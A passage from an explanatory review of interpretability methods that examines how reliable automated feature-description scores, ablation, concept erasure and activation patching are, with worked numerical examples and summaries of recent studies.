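| Text collection | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Text collection | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Random draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
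| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Wording | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

For simulation, the ICC was close to zero across random draws, so two scores for the same feature were no more alike than scores for two different features. Detection was much more consistent across explainers, with an ICC of 0.846 on Apertus. Fuzzing had a low ICC throughout, even when only the wording of the description changed. This makes fuzzing less reliable for comparing individual features, but it doesn't account for the result of Heap and colleagues, since their fuzzing scores did separate the control from the other networks.

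A low ICC means that the scores can't be used to rank the features. It doesn't necessarily mean that the scores vary widely, because even small errors will account for most of the variation if all the features are about equally easy to describe. Suppose a developer wants the ten best-described features out of 250. Two lists of ten chosen at random would share 0.4 features on average. When van der Ben and colleagues changed only the random draw, the top-ten lists for simulation, detection and purity shared about that many features, or even fewer.

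As they point out, scores can legitimately differ between text collections, since a feature that scores well on web pages and badly on computer code may be specialised for prose. But the scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text, where specialisation is a less likely explanation.

### Comparing types of SAE

Researchers often use average scores to argue that one type of SAE is more interpretable than another. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type of SAE and how much came from the procedure. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. The type of SAE had its largest share, 11%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. For all four scores and both models, the text collection,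 draw, explainer and wording together accounted for more variation than the type of SAE.

These percentages are rough, because the researchers compared only three types of SAE and two explainers and did not test every combination. Some comparisons of averages may still be correct, because errors in individual scores partly cancel out over hundreds of features. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the averages were stable in most conditions.

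Mean simulation scores on Pythia still ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text collection, while mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. The difference between types of SAE also depended on the score. The largest difference between two types on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, for simulation, but the same two types differed by only 0.01 for fuzzing. Jin and colleagues found that the four best types of SAE had average scores within 0.012 of each other, and they sensibly conclude only that their method does not significantly affect interpretability.

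Van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Comparing the wording of the descriptions is no substitute, because descriptions remained similar even when their scores differed a lot. The researchers used the same scorer throughout, so they did not measure how much the choice of scorer matters. The scoring model also produced the rewordings, which may have made the scores look more robust to wording than they are.

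They stress that they tested reliability (whether a score comes out the same again), not validity (whether it measures interpretability). For example, counting the letters in a description gives the same result every time, but it doesn't show whether the description is right.

### Texts that should activate a feature

The standard tests also rarely include texts that fit the description but leave the feature inactive, because researchers take their positive examples from texts on which the feature is active. A feature described as "harmful requests" could therefore get an excellent score while missing half of all harmful requests. A developer who used it in a safety monitor would then overestimate how many such requests the monitor catches.

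Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using descriptions. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity. In an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B, they found 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

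To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, the researchers asked people to judge some of them without knowing where they came from. People rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. The features, rather than the quality of the texts, therefore seem to account for most of the failures.

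One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. Jin and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word is active. Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity was lower on average in SAEs with more features.

Most of the features the researchers measured did well, but they had filtered out nearly four-fifths of those they sampled. Some were too rare, and others were no longer active when the researchers shortened the texts. The 6% therefore applies to fairly common features that need little context, and the rate for the whole dictionary could be different.

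### When a feature is active and what it does

Automated scores, like the experiments with people, can't show how a feature affects the output. A perfect description of the "round" feature would get the same score whether the feature made the model more likely to continue with "table" or had no effect. Paulo and Belrose call this kind of evaluation "entirely correlational". Some researchers instead ask a language model to predict from the description how intervening on the feature will change the output.

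Paulo and Belrose also describe a more demanding test from their earlier work, in which they replaced real activations in a running network with a language model's predictions. If the predictions had captured the information the network uses, it should have worked almost as well as before, but the results were mostly negative. A description can evidently be good enough to sort texts into active and inactive but too imprecise to predict activations that the rest of the network can use.

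### Finding out why a score is low

A low score has at least two possible causes. The feature may be active on unrelated texts, in which case no description will fit, or it may have a clear pattern that the explainer missed. Retraining the SAE could help with the first problem, and better prompts with the second. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps people distinguish these cases. It raises the concern that language models both write and judge the descriptions, so an error by the judge may go unnoticed.

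The tool collects descriptions of each feature from three language models and tests each one with three scores. An expert then reviews the features in stages:

1. The expert looks at pairs of similar features and marks those that divide one concept arbitrarily. Two features in their example are both active on tokens starting with "sta".
2. For each remaining feature, the expert looks for a pattern in the texts before reading the descriptions, and decides whether the descriptions capture it.
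3. If they don't, the expert decides whether the descriptions missed a pattern in spelling, missed a pattern in the context, or had no coherent pattern to describe.

Nobody could label by hand all 16,384 features in the SAE that Kim, Lee and colleagues use. Instead, an expert labels a small number, and a classifier learns from these labels to sort the rest. The tool first selects typical features for the expert to label, then uncertain cases.

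This puts people where their judgement is most useful, but a machine still labels most features. After the first stage, the classifier judges each feature by its automated scores, the agreement between its descriptions, and its activity statistics. If all three explainers make the same mistake and the scorer misses it, the feature may have numbers much like those of a well-described one. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because of shared biases, which is why they also use the scores. But Llama 3.1 70B, one of the explainers, is also the scorer for two of the three scores.

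### Judging an automated researcher

In these procedures, people decide which evidence the language model sees. An interpretability agent is a language model that also chooses its own experiments. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) built one with Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of circuits that other researchers had already analysed. The agent could use the logit lens, run activation patching and see which tokens an attention head drew on. It used such tools about 14 times per component and then described what the component does.

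Circuits have no answer key, so Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with those published by experts. A second model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the expert descriptions for that circuit. Across six published analyses, the agent did fairly well but rarely matched the experts completely. It did about as well as a version of Claude that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments.

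Some of the mismatches may not have been errors by the agent. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, it gave most weight to the previous token only 42% of the time. The expert label could still be right for the task the experts studied, where the head may behave more consistently. But an agent that described the head's usual behaviour would lose points for a reasonable answer.

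The matches are also hard to interpret, because the agent may already have known the answers. One of the circuits completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about this circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the circuit's individual heads and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the study. For another circuit, Claude could guess much of the published explanation from the task alone.

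To find out whether Claude used the evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones:

*result shown = (1 − α) · real result + α · scrambled result*

Accuracy changed little at lower values of *α* but fell substantially above 0.7. Claude must therefore have relied on the experiments to some extent, since memory alone would have worked just as well with scrambled results. Accuracy may have held steady at lower values because Claude filled gaps from memory or because it recognised the real pattern despite the noise.

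Comparing final answers also gives no credit for good research. The agent wrote new prompts to check whether its hypotheses held more generally, for instance by replacing "gave" with "talked to", but it got the same credit as a system that guessed.

As a partial alternative, Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change therefore serves as a distance between heads, and a good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the rest of its group and *b* its average distance to the nearest other group. The silhouette score is the average over all heads of

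*s = (b − a) / max(a, b)*

The score ranges from −1 to 1. On the five circuits tested, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores were between −0.13 and 0.07. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts, but in the fifth the score and agreement were almost unrelated.

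This test is harder to pass from memory, because a remembered grouping scores well only if the heads are interchangeable. But it evaluates only the grouping, so a system that grouped every head correctly and gave each group the wrong description would score the same as one that described them correctly.

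## Why is it hard to test an explanation by removing a representation?

Experiments with people and language models don't settle whether a network uses a representation. The most direct way to find out is to remove the representation and see whether the output changes. Researchers had already used this approach on inputs, where it is easier to see what can go wrong.

### Removing words and pixels

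*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes methods that delete, mask or replace one word at a time and treat the change in the output as the word's importance. Deleting "Colosseum" from the Colosseum prompt leaves "The is in the city of". If the model stops predicting "Rome", the cause could be the missing landmark or the broken sentence. Replacing the word with "stadium" keeps the sentence grammatical but adds new information.

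Redundancy can also hide a word's importance. If a review calls a film "dull and boring", a classifier may still label it negative after either adjective is removed alone, so both appear unimportant. Sun notes that scores for single words miss the combined influence of words.

For images, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019. They blanked out the pixels that a heat-map method ranked highest in every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured its accuracy. Because the new network had been trained on blanked-out images, their strange appearance was less likely to cause a drop in accuracy. Many popular heat-map methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels.

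But ROAR tests a different network from the one the heat maps describe. Suppose the original classifier recognised wolves by the snow. With the snow removed, the retrained network could learn to use the ears and do just as well, which would make a correct heat map look wrong. The blanked-out pixels may also form an outline that reveals the label. ROAR is therefore better at showing whether pixels contain information about the label than whether the original classifier used them.

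### Choosing a replacement

Nobody can delete an activation and leave a gap, because the next layer needs numbers to compute with. Ablation therefore always means replacing one value with another. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare several options:

- Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of inputs.
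- Resample ablation uses its output on another input, chosen at random.
- Optimal ablation, which they propose, uses the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions on a given task.

None of these values depends on the current input, so substituting any of them removes everything the component's output contained about that input. Researchers usually report the result as a necessity score, also used for circuits, which is the drop in a behaviour divided by its original strength.

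Suppose a model's output score is the value of one feature minus 3. On the input being studied, the feature is 5, so the score is 2. The feature's mean over many inputs is 4, and its value on one randomly chosen input is 2.

| Replacement | Feature | Output score | Drop | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | | |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mean | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Random sample | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1.5 |

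The model, feature and input are the same in every row, but the drop varies by a factor of five. A necessity of 0.5 seems to mean that the feature accounts for half the score, but a necessity of 2.5 would be hard to interpret.

Zero is a natural replacement value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most inputs, but not for the output of an attention head, which may never be close to zero. A value sampled at random from another prompt is one the model actually produces, but a single sample can be misleading. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) took replacement values from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially with the value used.

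Li and Janson choose between the options by asking how well the model could have done without the component. They measure damage as the average difference between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones:

*Δ = E[L(ablated model's prediction, original prediction)]*

Here *L* is a loss function. Random replacements do at least as much damage on average as the best constant, because the average damage across constants can't be lower than the minimum. If *L* is the squared difference, the best constant in the invented example is the mean, 4. A random sample would do twice as much damage on average, although it removes no more information.

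### States the network never produces

The extra damage occurs because the replacement value acts as false information. Li and Janson call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information about the input. The false value may make the model process the input as if it were a different one. It may also conflict with the other activations and create an off-distribution state, an internal state that ordinary inputs would not produce.

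Mean ablation can create such a state. If a feature is 8 on half of all inputs and 0 on the other half, its mean is 4, a value the network never computes. Resampling can also do this, because a value that is normal on one input may not fit with the other values on another. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations of two numbers that fill a circle. If the circle has radius 1 and is centred at the origin, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible activations. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that enough replacements will produce activations outside the shape unless it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

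Li and Janson tested how much the inserted value matters in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. They ablated MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and attention heads. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling, and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Each method removes all of the component's information about the input, so roughly two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted value.

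The choice of replacement also affects which components seem important. Li and Janson compared each method with counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a nearly identical prompt with different names and so should create fewer conflicts. Its ranking of components correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean and resample ablation, and only 0.590 with the one from zero ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that circuits also needed more components to perform well under zero ablation than under mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can put later, relevant ones in an off-distribution state.

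Optimal ablation reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The best constant may still contain some false information, and it need not be a value the component normally produces.

An off-distribution state doesn't always invalidate a result. If the next layer multiplies its input *h* by a matrix *W*, and the intervention adds a change *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then

*W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh*

The layer's output stays the same, however unusual *h + v* is. Grant and colleagues consider such a change to *h* harmless for claims about the output, but not necessarily for claims about the individual steps of the multiplication. They have no general method for identifying harmful cases. Some are hard to notice because the intervention has the expected effect, but through a pathway the model does not normally use.

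Researchers can at least measure how unusual a state is. *reward-lens* (2026) describes software for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It compares an altered activation *a* with the mean *μ* and covariance *Σ* of ordinary ones:

*D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))*

The software flags activations with *D* above 2. This threshold would make sense for a single number, but the typical distance grows with the number of entries. For normally distributed activations with 768 entries, *D* is usually close to √768, or about 28, so without further scaling the software would flag almost every ordinary activation. It also classifies a flagged state as harmful if the intervention has a large effect. This criterion can't separate false effects from real ones, since ablating an important component should also have a large effect.

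### Other components can compensate

Removing a component can also lead to the opposite error, where an important component seems not to matter. McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, other layers often made up for part of the loss. They named this the Hydra effect, though researchers now usually call it self-repair.

Researchers gave a model with seven billion parameters 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top answer (the raw score from which the model computes a probability). The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the later layers have responded. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected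 to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt the later layers.

In one case, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Some late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. For ablations at middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

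Suppose other components in the invented example similarly restore 60% of the 5 points lost to zero ablation, so the measured drop is 2 points. A second feature with a direct effect of 3 points and no backup would then seem more important, although it contributes less when the model is intact.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in single attention heads, using several models and ordinary text instead of a set of factual prompts. They define

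*self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect*

If ablating a head removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the compensation was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head. The results therefore can't be corrected by a fixed proportion, such as assuming that every drop is 60% too small.

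Some of the compensation doesn't come from a backup component at all. Before a language model computes its logits, it divides the final activation by a measure of its size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head that pointed in the same direction as the other components makes the activation smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If *r* is the old size divided by the new one,

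*change in logit = (r − 1) · original logit + r · change in direct effect*

If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and *r* = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale therefore offsets 38% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for around 30% of self-repair. They also show that the effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had helped predict that token.

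A low score caused by self-repair is arguably correct, because the model can do without the component. But researchers often want to know whether the intact model used the component. For that they can also report direct effects, although these miss whatever a component contributes through later layers. They can also ablate suspected backups together, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation was usually incomplete, so ablating a single component still provides some information.

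### Information in many directions

An explanation may also be about a property, such as a word's part of speech, rather than a component. A linear probe can find a direction that encodes the property, but other directions may encode it too. Suppose two entries of an activation vector both equal 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. A researcher who removes only the first will see no change in the model's output if later layers can use the second, and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use part of speech.

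In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues tried to remove a property completely and then checked whether a language model became worse at predicting words. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property from the activations.
2. Remove the direction *w* that the probe uses. If *w* has length one, the new activation is *h′ = h − (w · h)w*.
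3. Train another probe on the new activations, and repeat until a probe can do no better than guess.

Each round removes at least one direction, and more if the property has many classes. After many rounds, much of the activation may be gone, and the model could get worse for that reason alone. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of random directions. If this does as much damage, the original result is weak evidence that the model uses parts of speech.

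They also gave the model the correct labels after the removal, which should restore performance if the damage came from losing the part of speech. If performance doesn't recover, the procedure probably removed something else as well. Recovery is weaker evidence, because the correct part of speech is a helpful clue whether or not the model originally used it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that Elazar and colleagues tested six linguistic properties, including parts of speech, named entities and phrase boundaries, and that removing them clearly affected word prediction.

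The control task used for probes does not work for this test. A probe solves that task by memorising words. Elazar and colleagues point out that removing the directions the probe uses therefore also removes the language model's ability to tell words apart, which it needs for almost everything. Performance fell substantially when they tried it, but that drop is little help in judging whether their results for linguistic properties were valid.

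### Removing too little and too much

Newer methods erase a property in one step. They rely on the fact that a linear probe trained in the usual way can learn nothing about a two-valued property *z* if the average activation is the same for both values:

*E[h′ | z = 1] = E[h′ | z = 0]*

Mean projection does this by removing the direction that connects the two averages. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does it with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by squared distance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* recommends both over INLP because they should remove the target information more precisely.

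Even a precise method can damage other information when properties are correlated. Suppose a translation model uses one number, *a*, for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and another, *b*, for occupation (1 for doctors, −1 for nurses). Men and women are equally common in the data, but 80% of the men are doctors and 80% of the women are nurses, which gives a correlation of 0.6. Setting *a* to zero isn't enough to erase gender, because a probe can still guess it from the occupation and be right 80% of the time. LEACE also removes the part of *b* that is linearly related to *a*:

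*(a, b) becomes (0, b − 0.6a)*

The second number falls from 1 to 0.4 for a male doctor. If the model's score for the word "doctor" equals this number, the score also falls by 60%. A researcher could easily conclude that the model relied on gender, although it used only the occupation. Setting *a* to zero would have avoided this mistake but left some information about gender. No method can avoid both problems here, because the occupation is a clue to gender.

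The same example shows that a property can remain recoverable after linear erasure. The second number is now 0.4 for male doctors, −1.6 for male nurses, 1.6 for female doctors and −0.4 for female nurses. It averages 0 for both men and women, so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives each gender a probability of 50%. But anyone with a list of the four values could identify the gender every time, and so could a suitable nonlinear layer. Real activations are noisier, but the later layers of a network are also nonlinear. If erasing a property linearly has no effect, the model may not use the property, or it may use it in another way. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) describes erasure methods as removing only the information that can be recovered through a specified family of representations.

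The information may also have moved elsewhere. Wang and Lu studied image classifiers that rely partly on the background, for instance by using water as evidence for a waterbird. They paired each image with a version that had the background removed or replaced, ran the classifier on both, and copied the activations at the background's location from the second run into the first. They repeated this at every layer. If *z* is the original score for the predicted class, *z*₋ the score without the background cue and *z*ₗ the score after copying at layer *l*, the share of the background's influence that copying removes is

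*Wₗ = (z − zₗ) / (z − z₋)*

A value of 1 means that changing the activations had the same effect as changing the image. In 86% to 93% of the pairs, depending on the data and the classifier, *W* fell to a low level and stayed there for several layers. This happened at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network. By then, the differences between the two runs had started to spread beyond the background's location in most pairs.

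Some decline in the effect at later layers is inevitable, because many vision transformers take their answer from a separate token that collects information from the whole image, and changing the patches after that has no effect. The layer at which the decline happens is more informative, because it shows that a removal test can succeed at one layer and fail at a later one even if the classifier relies on the background throughout. Similarly, erasing the city from a language model's activation for "Colosseum" at layer 20 would do little if later tokens had already copied it. A researcher could erase it from every token at every layer, but this would increase the risk of damaging something else.

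### Do discovery scores predict the effects of ablation?

Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour usually look for SAE features whose activity rises and falls with that behaviour, then ablate the highest-ranked ones. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested whether this works on four language models with up to eleven tasks, including factual recall, arithmetic and antonyms.

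In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature at the top of the list barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd feature raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much as ablating the top feature did. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

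A discovery score can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value, and the output equals the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but ablating it has no effect. Ordinary data can't reveal this, because the two features never differ until somebody intervenes. Guo, Li and Chen prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which they don't vary on ordinary inputs, observations alone can't determine its effect without further assumptions about the network.

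Anyone with access to the weights has more than observations. They can compute the gradient *∇F*, which gives the rate at which the output *F* changes with each number in the activation. Multiplying it by the planned change *Δ* and averaging over prompts gives an estimate of the intervention's effect:

*α = E[Δ · ∇F]*

For ablations of single features that had some effect, estimates of this kind had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Estimates from a linear probe had the right sign in only 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss because it often predicted no effect, which the researchers counted as wrong. It made these predictions because it used only the last token, where many of the features were never active. A probe that averaged over all tokens largely fixed this problem but still tended to overestimate the effects.

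Guo, Li and Chen then used each method to select up to ten features per task and ablated them together on new prompts. The features chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in every combination of model and task. On three of the four models, the gradient also did better than FDFI, a discovery score that allows for dependence between features, but FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B.

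This is good evidence that discovery scores are a poor basis for choosing what to ablate, at least for the one SAE tested in each model. The advantage of gradients is less surprising, since they estimate the quantity the test measures. Gradient estimates also become less accurate for large changes. Even when the effect of zero ablation is predicted correctly, the intervention may still create an off-distribution state, or other components may compensate for it.

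### Controls for a removal test

Suppose ablating a feature reduces a chat model's refusals of dangerous requests from 90% to 60%. Before calling it a refusal feature, a researcher should check how often ablating other features does the same. A fair comparison uses random features from the same layer that are active about as often and as strongly, so that ablating them changes the activations by a similar amount. If 4 of 99 such features reduce refusals by at least 30 points, the probability of a drop this large by chance is about (4 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 5%, which is much weaker evidence than the 30-point drop alone would suggest. When a property is erased by removing many directions, the comparison should remove equally many random directions, as in *Amnesic Probing*.

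The researcher should also try several replacement values and report all the results. In the invented example, all three replacements lowered the score, so the direction of the effect was reliable even though its size was not. If zero ablation lowered refusals and mean ablation raised them, it would be unclear whether the feature promotes refusal. Similarly, a feature that ranks first under one method and twentieth under another has no clear rank. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations from their normal range, and repeating the intervention in other contexts.

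Finally, the researcher should measure behaviours that the feature is not supposed to affect. Almost any serious damage to a model will make it refuse fewer requests, for example by leaving it unable to write coherent sentences. If arithmetic and translation get worse along with refusal, the feature may still play a part in refusal, but "refusal feature" would be the wrong description of it, because some components serve many purposes. For example, a head that copies information from one token to the next could be necessary for all three.

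## Why is it hard to test an explanation by adding or replacing a representation?

Removing a representation can show that a model needs it, but many kinds of damage would have the same effect on the output. A more specific test is to insert a different representation and predict the new output. If an activation encodes Paris, copying it into the model's run on a prompt about Rome should make the model answer "Paris", which damage alone is unlikely to do. But the inserted activation can also produce the predicted answer in a way the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

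### Three runs and a fraction

Activation patching, the test used earlier on the Colosseum prompt, takes three runs of the model:

1. The source run, on the Eiffel Tower prompt, provides the layer-20 activation for "Tower".
2. The target run, on the Colosseum prompt, gives the original answer, "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the saved activation replaces the layer-20 activation for "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum".

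The earlier tokens and the layers below 20 stay as they were in the target run. Later layers and later tokens compute with the new activation, and the answer becomes "Paris". Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the activation was sufficient to produce the source behaviour in the target context. This is a weaker claim than that a circuit is sufficient, which means the circuit works with the rest of the network ablated. Here the rest of the network was intact and still had to carry the information to the last token and turn it into a word.

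The direction of copying also matters. *reward-lens*, the software for studying models that score answers, can copy activations between a model's run on a good answer and its run on a bad one. Copying from the bad answer's run into the good one's tests whether a component is necessary, and copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient. If the model needs two components to recognise a good answer, overwriting either one ruins the score, so both are necessary. But copying only one into the bad answer's run doesn't raise the score, so neither is sufficient. If either component can replace the other, each is sufficient but neither is necessary.

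Researchers often report how much of the difference between the two runs the patch recovers. Let *M* be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

*recovery = (M_patched − M_target) / (M_source − M_target)*

Suppose *M* is −2 in the target run, 3 in the source run and 2 in the patched run. Recovery is 4/5, or 0.8. For another pair of prompts, the three values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5, so recovery is 0.6/0.1, or 6. The second patch changed the model's preference by only 0.6, compared with 4 for the first, but its score is more than seven times as high because *M* was almost the same in the source and target runs.

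One such pair can distort an average. Nine pairs with a recovery of 0.8 and one with a recovery of 6 average 1.32, which wrongly suggests that the typical patch overshot the source run. Dividing the total change by the total difference instead gives 36.6/45.1, or 0.81. Barez and colleagues also mention a recent version of the score that stays between 0 and 1. Choosing prompts with clearly different answers avoids most of the problem.

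### Adding a vector or swapping a direction

Steering adds a vector to an activation instead of replacing the activation. A researcher could subtract the mean activation for monuments in Rome from the mean for monuments in Paris, add the resulting vector to the Colosseum activation, and see whether the answer changes. The researcher doesn't need a matching source prompt for each test, but has to decide how much of the vector to add.

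Copying a whole activation is a blunt test of a claim about the city, because the Eiffel Tower's height and architect may come along with it. The researcher can instead swap only the value along one direction. If *v* is a direction of length one,

*h_patched = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target)v*

The rest of the target's activation stays the same.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which direction or group of directions to swap. The researcher writes down an algorithm the model might be following, such as "identify the monument, look up its city, answer with the city". DAS then learns a matrix *W* that turns each activation *h* into a new list *z = Wh*, in which a few entries are reserved for the city. It swaps those entries between two prompts, converts the result back into an activation, and runs the rest of the model. Training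 leaves the model unchanged and adjusts *W* until the model gives the answers the algorithm predicts.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. A stricter test also requires that swapping the city leave answers about the monument's height unchanged. This would help distinguish an activation that encodes the city from one that only identifies the monument.

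Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a variable spread over many neurons, which copying neurons one at a time would miss. But DAS is trained to find any direction that produces the predicted answers, so it may find one the model doesn't normally use.

### A swap through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the danger with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number *x*, computes three hidden numbers (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs

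*y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃*

The output always equals the input. *h₁* varies with the input but does not affect the output. *h₂* could affect the output but is dormant, since it is always zero. Only *h₃* carries the information that the network uses.

Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping *h₃* changes the output to 5, as expected. Swapping the value along the direction halfway between *h₁* and *h₂* has the same effect:

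| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap *h₃* | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the direction between *h₁* and *h₂* | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both swaps have a recovery of 1, but in the last row *h₃* still has its old value, and the new answer comes entirely from *h₂*. This swap works because the direction combines a number that differs between the two inputs with a number that can change the output, and neither would be enough alone.

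Real networks allow many such combinations. Each MLP block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768. The matrix therefore ignores at least 2,304 independent directions, three-quarters of the total.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the task about Mary and John. GPT-2 small needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second to give the right name. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this information at the last token in each of two places: the activation after layer 8, where earlier work suggested the information should be, and the inside of that layer's MLP block, which had seemed to contribute very little.

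They then removed the part of each direction that the next matrix ignores and repeated the swap. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell and how often the answer changed. A fall of more than 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
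| DAS direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |

Swapping everything inside the MLP slightly helped the model, but swapping a single direction there removed nearly half of its preference. Removing the ignored part of that direction eliminated most of the effect, as expected if the direction worked like the last row of the toy example. The direction found in the main activation hardly depended on any ignored part.

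They expect similar directions in every MLP layer between two components that exchange a piece of information, and think it implausible that all these layers represent that information. They also suggest that dormant pathways explain why, as Hase and colleagues had found, a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact whether or not the layer seemed to store it. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway.

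### Is it an illusion?

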